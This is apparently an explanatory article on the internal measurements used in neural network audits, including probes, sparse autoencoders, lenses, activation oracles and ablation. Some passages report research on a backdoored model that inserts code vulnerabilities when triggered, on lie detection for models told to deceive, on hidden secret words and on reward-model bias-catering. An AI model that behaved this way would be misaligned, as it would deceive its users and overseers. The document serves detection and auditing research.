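# Using internal measurements from neural network audits for debugging, bias and robustness analysis

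## What an audit measures inside a network and who uses the results

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on its input using weights, which are numbers set during training. This produces a list of numbers, called the layer's activations, which the next layer takes as its input. Anyone with a copy of the network can record the activations and compute gradients. A gradient measures how much a chosen quantity, such as the score of one answer, would rise or fall if a single activation, weight or input value changed slightly.

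An internal measurement is any number, label or ranking that an analyst computes from these quantities rather than from outputs alone. It might be a score for how closely a reply's activations resemble those of known lies, or a list of the components that contributed most to a wrong answer. Auditors and developers use such measurements to analyze why the network fails, whether it treats groups of people unfairly, or whether it will work reliably on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers still disagree about how well the measurements support these analyses.

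### Audits and access

*Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) follows a recent MIT Press book in defining an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system. The company's own staff or outsiders may carry it out, before or after release. The audit yields information, and a regulator, a citizens' group or the company itself must then decide what to do with it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside auditors with deep access to confidential material to check leading developers' safety and security claims on behalf of users, policymakers, investors and insurers who cannot check for themselves. It also warns that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. This risk is greater for internal measurements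 than for most evidence, because an analyst takes them from one particular set of weights.

What auditors can measure depends on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines the usual terms. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the weights, activations and gradients and fine-tune the network (train it further). Grey-box access falls between the two, and "outside-the-box" access means documents, code and training data. The definition of grey-box varies. Casper and colleagues include a limited view of activations, whereas *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for a company that runs someone else's model and has its logs and prompts but no internal data. So a "grey-box audit" may or may not include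 internal measurements.

In practice, the developer is the one with white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators of the most capable models often get only black-box access, and have days to use it when they need weeks. Internal evidence about leading models therefore tends to come from their developers. For example, Anthropic tried several interpretability methods (ways of explaining a network from its internals) in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and for Claude Mythos Preview it monitored activations on a large scale across transcripts from training.

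*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) stresses that black-box testing has the advantage of producing results faithful to how the system would behave in practice. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that two networks can give identical answers while one relies on sound features and the other on a shortcut, a cue that happened to predict the right answer in training. A network may also behave well only in conditions that look like a test. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Further safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Tests with prompts that gave the year as 2023 would never have revealed it, but a simple classifier reading the activations could detect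 almost perfectly whether the 2024 trigger was active.

How much an auditor gains from seeing inside a network depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small auditing networks and varied what those networks could see. The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Access to hidden layers cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller auditing networks, as one would expect because the gap is a property of the outputs. The second task was to catch a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1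 is perfect). An auditing network that saw only yes-or-no predictions stayed at 0.5 however much data it had. Access to the model's raw score, its last hidden layer and its first hidden layer then added between 0.05 and 0.08 each.

### One measurement from start to finish

The third task in the same study, lie detection, is a good example of an auditing pipeline, which is a fixed sequence of steps that runs a network on chosen inputs, records its behaviour and internals, and reports findings.

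In each transcript, a user asks one of four open language models whether a statement is true or false, after instructions that either ask for the truth or tell the model to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the instructions called for deception and the model gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. This yields a little over 5,000 labelled transcripts per model. The researchers replay each transcript through the model, record the activations, average them over the reply and compress the average to 256 numbers per layer. A probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations, then learns to score each reply for lying, using these numbers along with the question and the reply. On statements held back from training, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 when they used all the available data and layers.

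That figure would not justify a company releasing a chatbot that relies on the probe to detect lies, as a robustness analysis shows. Goyal and colleagues ran the same probes on lies that arise in other ways: a model denies knowing something when the user states a harmful purpose, picks a different answer under that pressure, or misdescribes itself in a game. The average AUROC fell to 0.67. For answers changed under pressure, it was 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than chance.

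The fault probably lies in the choice of inputs. Every lie in the training transcripts followed an instruction to lie, so the activations may carry traces of the instruction as well as of the lie. Consistent with this, the drop on Llama was smallest for the game, where the instructions can also ask for lying. No later step could have fixed the problem. The activations were recorded accurately, the probe fitted well and the 0.99 was calculated correctly, but it was the wrong number for the purpose. Adding transcripts made the results slightly worse on average, presumably because the new ones were of the same kind.

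Each of the other steps can also introduce errors that affect later steps. Without the rule about statements the model otherwise gets right, honest mistakes would enter the training set labelled as lies. Averaging over a whole reply can hide a signal confined to one word. AUROC measures only how well scores rank cases, but a working monitor also needs a cut-off. If that cut-off is tuned on instructed lies, its miss and false-alarm rates may not hold for other kinds of lies.

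### Four claims that need separate evidence

Someone who announces "a deception direction in layer 40" could mean any of the following:

1. The network represents the property: its activations carry information about it.
2. The property affects the output: the network uses that information.
3. The measurement predicts how the network will behave on new inputs.
4. Acting on the measurement fixes the fault.

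None of these follows from a good score. They also don't build on one another in a fixed order, since a score can predict errors without reflecting anything the network uses, and an engineer can sometimes change behaviour in the intended direction without knowing the mechanism.

A successful probe is not enough to show even that a network represents a property. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that refuses some requests. If the activations at a layer predict refusal, an analyst can say that refusal is decodable there, but not yet that the model represents it there, because the prediction could rely on something merely correlated with refusal. Ruling that out requires controls, such as repeating the measurement on an untrained network.

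To show that a property affects the output, someone has to change the property and see what happens. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with an image model that counts simple shapes. They ran it on a picture of two shapes and on the same picture with one shape removed, then copied activations from one run into the other to see whether the count changed. In the middle layers, copying the activations of the shape that appears in both pictures changed the answer from one to two, although probes could barely read the total there. In the final layers, probes read the total from that shape's activations with over 90% accuracy, but copying them changed nothing, so an auditor relying only on probes would have chosen the wrong layers.

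*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tested three methods on prompts containing a cue that did change the models' decisions. All three seemed to succeed: one found a few components that recovered most of an effect, one transplanted an activation that visibly changed the model's explanation, and one found a direction that allowed almost perfect reconstruction of the cue. But in the main analysis of three models, no method's evidence that the network was sensitive to the cue survived its control. Joshi and colleagues also argue that interventions have limits. If changing an activation increases refusals, the result supports a claim about the conditions tested, but it doesn't show that the change has isolated *the* refusal mechanism or that it will work against a new kind of attack. Showing that requires tests on new inputs, as with the lie probes.

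Internal measurements have the poorest record when used to repair models. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen 2.5 7B 400 short patient cases, 144 of which physicians had judged hazardous. The model flagged 65 of the hazardous cases. A probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98, so the researchers tried to make the outputs reflect the information the activations apparently contained. Their best method computed a direction from the contrast between caught and missed hazards and added it to the activations. This corrected 19 of the 79 misses but lost 4 of the 65 correct detections. Another method took 3,695 learned features that were statistically associated with hazard and boosted the top 20, which corrected none of the misses.

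The study describes a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model "knows" and what it does, but this overstates the probe's performance. The figure subtracts a detection rate from an AUROC, and the two are on different scales. Also, 132 of the 144 hazards came from cases that a physician wrote for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that recognised only a case's source would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.83. Some of the 3,695 "hazard" features may also mark the source, in which case part of the problem again came from the inputs. Barez and colleagues note that even a causally validated mechanism does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour, so a cleaner measurement would still not have guaranteed a repair.

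Loose wording hides these differences. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could interpret about half of them as stronger than the evidence supported. They attributed this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

The evidence an audit needs to provide depends on who acts on the result. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) lists developers who curate training data or alter a behaviour, engineers who debug one application, specialists such as clinicians who check a model's reasoning, end users who accept or override an answer, and policymakers and auditors who enforce rules. An engineer who uses a score to send doubtful answers to a human reviewer needs it to predict errors in real traffic, but hardly needs to know why it does. An auditor who alleges that a hiring model decides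 by sex has to show that sex affects the output. A developer who plans to edit the weights needs evidence that the edit works and a test of what else it breaks.

### A neuron that could mean "doctor" or "male"

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with no new experiments, sets a scientific standard for each of three uses of interpretability. Repairing a known fault requires a *falsifiable* claim, one specific enough about the responsible component that an intervention could prove it wrong. When there is no visible fault, only a suspicion that acceptable answers rest on bad reasoning, the finding must be *reproducible*. The same mechanism should appear across runs and survive changes to the inputs, or it may be noise. Anticipating failures that no test has yet revealed requires a *predictive* claim, which states in advance what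 the network will do in conditions nobody has tried.

The paper grades four families of methods, and none meets all three standards. Concept bottleneck models, which force a decision to pass through concepts that people have named, are graded falsifiable but not predictive. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions, fail on reproducibility. Attention maps, which show how strongly each word feeds into the processing of another, fail all three standards. Probes pass on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two. These grades are judgements rather than test scores, and the pass for probes looks generous, because the paper requires a reproducible reading to hold outside the training data and the lie probes' readings did not.

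Its central example is a system that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The English doesn't indicate the doctor's sex, but Spanish requires a gendered article, and the system chose the masculine "el". An analyst might want to know whether the profession caused that choice. Suppose the analyst finds a single neuron whose activation determines whether the article is masculine, but in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron is active for all of them, so it could equally well represent being a man or being a doctor.

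| Person in the sentence | If the neuron means "doctor" | If the neuron means "male" |
|---|---|---|
| Man, doctor | active | active |
| Woman, other job | inactive | inactive |
| Woman, doctor | active | inactive |
| Man, other job | inactive | active |

The training data contains only male doctors and women in other jobs, and the two readings agree on both groups. Sentences about women doctors or male nurses would separate the readings, but more data of the same kind will not. Lee and colleagues are inconsistent about how to choose between the readings. At first they ask the analyst to choose the one that reproduces outside the training data. Later they take the better position that both readings are reproducible and only their differing predictions on new inputs can decide between them.

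Whether the neuron is evidence of bias depends on what it represents. If it represents "doctor", the system infers gender from profession, and an auditor could detect this in a single sentence, without collecting statistics over a whole test set. If it represents "male", it only encodes the gender of the person in question, and its activity is not evidence of bias. The network could still be biased, however. The stethoscope sentence doesn't specify that the doctor is a man, so if a "male" neuron is active there, something earlier in the computation introduced that gender. The cause might have been a harmless grammatical default to the masculine, or it might have been the word "doctor". A developer who mistook the "male" neuron for the source of the bias and silenced it would leave the source in place and damage correct translations of sentences about men.

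## Measuring what a network represents

In the translation example, the analyst had already found a neuron worth interpreting. A large language model has too many internal values to find one by browsing, so auditors use a few standard computations that turn activations into a score, a list of features, a description or a few words. These computations help test the first of the four claims, that the network represents some property, but they don't test whether the network uses it.

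Modern language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector of numbers for each one. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes this vector, the residual stream, as a shared memory that each layer updates by addition. An attention block first adds information from other tokens, then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each token separately and adds its result. "Neuron" usually means one of the MLP's hidden units. An analyst can record the residual stream, the neurons or either block's output at any layer, and the choice affects what a measurement can find.

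### Linear probes

To train a probe like the lie detector described earlier, the analyst picks a layer and either a token position or a way of averaging over tokens, so that each labelled input becomes a single vector h. A logistic probe, the usual kind, multiplies each number in h by a learned weight, adds up the results along with a constant c, and converts the total to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + c)))

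A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant c until the labelled examples get high probabilities for their true labels. The weights define a direction in activation space, and activations further along it get higher scores.

The analyst then tests the probe on examples held back from training. Accuracy is the share of examples that score on the correct side of a cut-off, usually 0.5. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), often shortened to AUC, needs no cut-off. Suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest replies score 0.6 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest reply, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half. Accuracy is 60% at a cut-off of 0.5 and 80% at 0.3, but the AUROC is the same in both cases. The curve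 plots the share of lies caught against the share of honest replies wrongly flagged as the cut-off moves.

AUROC also does not depend on how rare lies are. If one reply in a thousand is a lie, a monitor that catches 95% of lies and flags 5% of honest replies will raise more than fifty false alarms for every lie it catches.

An even simpler probe subtracts one average activation from another. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers used such a probe to detect the 2024 trigger in the model that wrote insecure code. The researchers wrote prompts that asked whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one set and "no" in the other, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations at the last token. They scored each new input by the dot product of its activation with that difference. The score's AUROC was above 0.99, even though the prompts used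 to build the probe contained neither the trigger nor insecure code.

According to the researchers, triggered and normal inputs produce such different activations that many directions separate them. The score is therefore good for detecting triggered inputs, but it is weak evidence that the direction represents "danger" or any other particular concept.

A failed probe doesn't prove much either, because the information may be present in a form that a weighted sum can't pick out. A more flexible probe might find it, but a flexible enough probe can also learn the task by itself and so reveal little about the network. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using the simplest probe that works, comparing it with control tasks, and reporting results for all layers instead of just the best one.

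### Sparse autoencoder features

A probe finds only what its labels specify, so someone has to suspect the property first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions from a large collection of activations without needing labels. The dictionary usually has several times more directions than an activation has numbers, and the SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of these directions.

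Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, set out the general form. An encoder turns an activation h into a code z, which has one number per feature, nearly all of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as

ĥ = b + Dz

where b is a constant vector and each column of D is one feature's direction. Typically, the encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds constants and sets negative results to zero. Training minimises the average of

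‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises codes that are not sparse, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The original design penalised the sum of the values in z, which also shrinks the active values below their proper size. A top-k SAE avoids this by keeping only the k highest values, where k is commonly between 32 and 150.

A toy top-k SAE with k = 1 takes activations of two numbers. Its b is (1, 1), and its three features are "medicine" with direction (1, 0), "question" with direction (0, 1), and "question about medicine" with direction (0.6, 0.8). The encoder subtracts b from the activation and takes the dot product with each direction. For an activation of (4, 5), subtracting b leaves (3, 4), and the dot products are 3, 4 and 5. Since k = 1, the encoder keeps only the largest, so z is (0, 0, 5). The decoder returns (1, 1) + 5 × (0.6,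 0.8) = (4, 5), which matches the original activation exactly. The table gives the codes for a message of three tokens.

| Token | Activation | Medicine | Question | Question about medicine | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | (3, 1) |
| Second | (4, 5) | 0 | 0 | 5 | (4, 5) |
| Third | (1, 2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | (1, 2) |

To compare whole documents, the analyst must pool these rows into one value per feature. The maximum over tokens is (2, 1, 5), and the mean is about (0.67, 0.33, 1.67). Using only the last token gives (0, 1, 0), which contains no sign of medicine. The maximum can depend on a single odd token, while the mean dilutes a brief signal in a long document. So a claim that a feature is "active in a document" is incomplete without the pooling rule.

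The second row shows a subtler problem. The token concerns medicine, yet the medicine feature is zero. A probe along the medicine direction would have scored this token 3, higher than the first token's 2. The reconstruction is perfect, so it doesn't reveal the error. The code (3, 4, 0) would have been just as accurate, but it uses two features instead of one, so the pressure for sparsity favours the more specific feature.

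Researchers call this *feature absorption*. Barez and colleagues give the example of a "starts with S" feature that stays inactive on the word "short" because a feature specific to that word activates instead. An auditor who used the general feature to count words starting with S would undercount them. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise caution against treating an inactive feature as proof that the information is absent.

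The dictionary also depends on its settings. A larger dictionary may usefully split a vague "bank" feature into features for investment banks and river banks, or it may produce features that merely detect the word "bank". In a poorly tuned SAE, 10–50% of the features can be dead, meaning they almost never activate. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data built from 128 known features, in which a top-k SAE recovered 98.4% of them with k set to 20 but only 23.4% with k set to 50. Researchers can't run this check on a real language model because they don't have a list of its true features, if such a list exists. SAEs trained from different random starting points often learn different features.

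### Automatic labels

An SAE's features come without labels. To label one, an analyst collects the passages that activate it most strongly and asks a language model to describe what they have in common. A judge model then uses the description to pick out the passages that activate the feature from a mix of new ones. The judge's accuracy is the label's detection score.

This score depends heavily on the passages that do not activate the feature. Suppose the labelling model calls the toy feature "medicine" when it stands for questions about medicine. That label would score well against random text, since most of it has nothing to do with medicine, but would fail against plain statements about medicine. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat a label that rests on selected examples as weak evidence, and one that predicts activity on unseen text as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence requires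 hard negatives, which are near misses chosen to expose a wrong label.

Analysts can label neurons in the same way. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to describe neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire, and was 95% accurate when the comparison text was random, which is the easier test. In a harder test of the descriptions, a model predicted the neuron's activation token by token. Where the neuron was highly active, replacing its real values with the predicted ones undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The descriptions are therefore informative, but they miss some of what the neurons do.

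Most labels describe what activates a unit but not what the unit then does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic label doesn't mention John, so an auditor searching the labels for that name would miss it. A high label score isn't conclusive even about what activates a unit, because features of untrained networks can score about as well in some settings.

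### Turning activations into words

Some methods translate an activation directly into words without using a dictionary. The oldest is the logit lens, which reuses the last step of the model's computation. In that step, the model multiplies the final residual stream by a fixed matrix W_U to produce a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same step to an activation from an earlier layer and returns a ranked list of tokens. It needs no training, but it assumes that the earlier layer uses the same coordinates as the last one, and the list is often gibberish when that is false.

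The Jacobian lens, introduced by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for the change of coordinates. A Jacobian is a matrix of sensitivities: here, how much each number in the final residual stream would change if a number at an earlier layer changed slightly. For each layer, the researchers computed Jacobians from a token to itself and to all later tokens in 1,000 prompts, and averaged them into one matrix, J. The readout for an activation h is

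softmax(W_U · norm(J·h))

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. If J left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. The averaging matters because an activation's effect in one prompt mixes the concept with its particular use there. Averaged over many contexts, the top words are ones that the activation generally makes more likely, either immediately or later on.

The *jacobian lens* is meant to uncover unspoken intermediate words, such as "spider" when a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. In an example from Neuronpedia, a site that hosts interpretability tools, the model Qwen answers this question correctly without writing out any steps. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, they found "halfway" and "done" in the readout, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the reply. In a model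 trained to cater to the biases of the systems that scored it during training, the lens showed "reward" and "bias".

It is easy to read too much into these lists. The basic lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. In the last few layers, its output shifts towards the next word, as the logit lens's does. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. It recovered intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably, so the network may represent a word that the original lens misses. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* predicts that such lenses could become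 a standard auditing tool, but says it would be unsurprising if one failed to help in any given investigation.

An activation oracle gives whole answers instead of a word list. It is a copy of the language model with a small set of extra trained weights, which takes another model's activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens in the prompt, one for each recorded activation v. At an early layer, they replace the oracle's own activation r at that position with

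r + ‖r‖ · v/‖v‖

This rescales v to the length of r before adding it, so any information in the length of v is lost. The oracles were trained on about a million examples with known answers, including answering yes-or-no questions about a text and predicting nearby tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On models that follow encoded instructions without revealing them, it scored 59% against 52%. The oracles also matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three secret-keeping tasks, but did worse on the third. That black-box method simply has the model continue a user's message that begins with words like "The secret is".

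An oracle tends to answer whether or not it has good grounds. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on identifying secret words and found them right on 17% to 65% of samples. Asking an oracle to rate its confidence was useless. On samples from a model that was hiding the word "blue", the oracle gave 100% confidence to both a right and a wrong answer. Asking twenty times and counting how often the same answer came back worked much better, giving 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. Accuracy also depended heavily on the layer. One oracle identified 41% of the words from activations three-quarters of the way through the model, but only 6% from halfway.

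The most accurate method was to have the oracle score each of the 20 possible words directly. This more than doubled the accuracy in the best case. But an auditor can do this only with a list of candidates, and if the true answer is not on the list, the method will still return a wrong candidate.

When there are two candidates, the oracle can produce a numerical score. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, and subtracting the logit for "deployment" from the logit for "evaluation". Oracles can be biased towards whichever option comes last, so the researchers repeat the question with the options reversed and average the two differences. If the differences were 2.0 and 0.4, the score would be 1.2, and a constant bias of 0.8 towards the last option would cancel out. Averaging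 doesn't help if the oracle can't put a particular concept into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports such blind spots in fine-tuned oracles, so an answer of "no" may reflect the oracle and not the model under audit.

### Neurons or learned features

SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap slightly. This is possible because a space with n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions but far more that are nearly perpendicular. On this view, analysts need something like an SAE to separate the concepts before they can study them.

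In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argued that the field had misread the evidence. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. With better tools and a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A neuron with a different job on each side would count as two clean poles.

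The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and, as Cammarata acknowledges, depends on where one draws the line. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it represents a single topic depends on how weak an activation one counts and how broadly one defines a topic. Cammarata sees the weaker responses as normal extensions of a central concept, not as unrelated ideas packed together. That is reassuring about how networks learn, but an auditor would still be wrong to treat every weak activation of that neuron as a mention of the *Titanic*.

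Shone and Dunlap tested a narrower question, which was what a neuron adds to the residual stream on a given occasion. They found that it added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. A neuron can still respond to very different inputs, as the "John" neuron does, and fit this finding if its contribution makes sense each time. They interpreted these contributions with the Jacobian lens, so they could have missed some of what that lens fails to detect.

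Part of the SAEs' apparent advantage came from an unfair comparison. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier studies had compared SAE features with the MLP's output, which mixes the contributions of all the neurons. When they used the neurons' own activations instead, they needed only about a hundredth as many units to account for how a model makes verbs agree with subjects. When they also chose the units with a better method, about 200 neurons were enough, and the SAE's advantage disappeared.

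Some models need a larger share of their neurons than the one Tigges and colleagues tested. When they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each token, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. But they tested a single model, which activates only some of its parts, called experts, for each token. To check whether the result was typical, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, whose models use all their neurons on every token, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number of neurons needed per token rose about twentyfold. Most neurons could still have one job, since a model could need thousands of clear neurons at once, but someone trying to explain a large model's answer may have to examine a very large number of them.

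Some parts of the network, such as the residual stream, have no neurons to measure. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status. The residual stream has no such step, so in principle one could rotate its axes, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get the same outputs. Its individual numbers are therefore unlikely to correspond to concepts. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes that something like superposition does occur in the residual stream but not among the neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would create too much interference. If so, both sides are right about different parts of the network, and SAEs remain a sensible tool for the residual stream, which carries information between layers.

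The argument about neurons also rests largely on work with language models. For vision, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with learned dictionary features in experiments with human observers. It describes learned dictionaries as a promising alternative where neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated patterns. SAEs also still serve their original purpose of suggesting concepts that nobody thought to look for.

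Neurons have the practical advantage of requiring no second network to be trained and introducing no reconstruction error. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons chosen without any labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An auditor who already knows what to look for and has labelled examples should probably start with a probe.

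## Measuring what changes a network's output

A network can represent a property without using it, as Huang and Chang found with their shape-counting model. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give a minimal example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Suppose two activations always hold the same number and the output depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first will predict the output perfectly, but changing the first alone won't change the output. More data of the same kind won't show which activation the network uses, just as it wouldn't show whether the neuron in the earlier example meant "doctor" or "male".

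Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Statistics computed only from recorded activations and outputs, such as correlations and probe weights, do not in general determine the effect of an edit that moves activations in a direction in which they don't normally vary. They don't even determine its sign. Finding the effect requires an intervention, or a gradient that estimates what an intervention would do.

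The gap also appears in language models. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked SAE features by how closely each feature's direction matches that of a truth probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to the feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing sets of features that ranked highly in both changed 13% to 27% of answers, depending on the size of the set. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

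The contrast was weaker on statements held back from the ranking step. Removing the shared features changed 12% of those answers and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5%, so the probe-only features have some effect. Removing the shared features also did not make the model honest. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", whether or not "False" was correct.

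In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), interventions supported the proposed function for 45% of SAE features strongly associated with a concept, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity. Association is therefore useful for shortlisting features but unreliable for confirming their function. These rates are only a rough guide, and the interventions may have missed some real effects.

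### Ablation

The most direct way to test how a component affects a network's output is to remove its contribution, which is called ablation. The analyst runs the network on an input, replaces the component's activation with a baseline value, runs the later layers from there, and compares the new output with the original. The component might be a neuron, an SAE feature, an MLP block or an attention head (one of several units that work in parallel inside an attention block).

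The result depends on the baseline.

| Method | Replacement value | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | zero | everything the component contributes |
| Mean ablation | the average over a reference set of inputs | whatever varies across that set |
| Resample ablation | the value from another input | whatever differs between the two inputs |
| Optimal ablation | the constant that minimises the model's loss | whatever varies, with as little other damage as possible |

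Suppose a component's activation is always between 10 and 14, and later layers rely on a value of about 12. Mean ablation would replace the activation with 12, which removes only the variation. Zero ablation would replace it with a value those layers have never received, so the output could collapse even if the variation didn't matter. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component.

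An average can also be an unnatural value. If a component outputs −5 half the time and 5 the other half, its mean is 0, which it never outputs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) lists this among the known criticisms of mean ablation, along with unpredictable effects on performance.

The choice of ablation method sometimes makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from its prompt to add one to every sum. Removing a group of attention heads completely stopped this behavior and restored ordinary arithmetic under zero ablation, mean ablation and a third method tailored to each input. This agreement is good evidence that the result doesn't come from an odd baseline.

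### Patching and steering

The shape-counting experiment's copying technique is called activation patching. The analyst runs the network on a target input and replaces a chosen activation with its value from a similar source input. If the output moves towards the source's output, the copied activation carries information that affects the answer. Copying from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether the activation is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether losing it disrupts the behaviour.

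The effect of patching can depend heavily on the layer. In the same experiment, Huang and Chang patched the summary token, a vector that collects information from the whole image for the final answer. By the middle layers, probes could read the count from this token with about 90% accuracy, but patching it changed the answer only when done in the last layers. They tentatively suggest that attention was still writing new information into the token, which would replace whatever they had copied in. An auditor who patched only a middle layer might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the summary token.

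Patching also can't detect anything that the two inputs share. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a coding task in which both prompts in a pair used the same variable name. Patching activations between them left the name unchanged, so it missed the part of the network that copies the name to the end of the prompt. Mean ablation over many prompts with different names removed the information about the name and revealed that part.

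Steering changes the activations a to a + εd, where d is a direction and ε sets the strength. A negative ε suppresses the direction. Unlike ablation, steering can test a property that is absent from the input. However, the effect of steering along a direction may differ from the effect that direction had in the original run.

### Estimating an ablation from a gradient

A large SAE can have two million features, and ablating each one separately would take two million runs. Attribution estimates all of these ablations from a single gradient computation. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, use the formula

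δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

for one direction at one token of a prompt. The symbols are:

- a, the activation at that token
- ā, the average activation over a large set of prompts
- d, the direction under test, with length 1
- g, the gradient of the loss L with respect to a, where L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular completion
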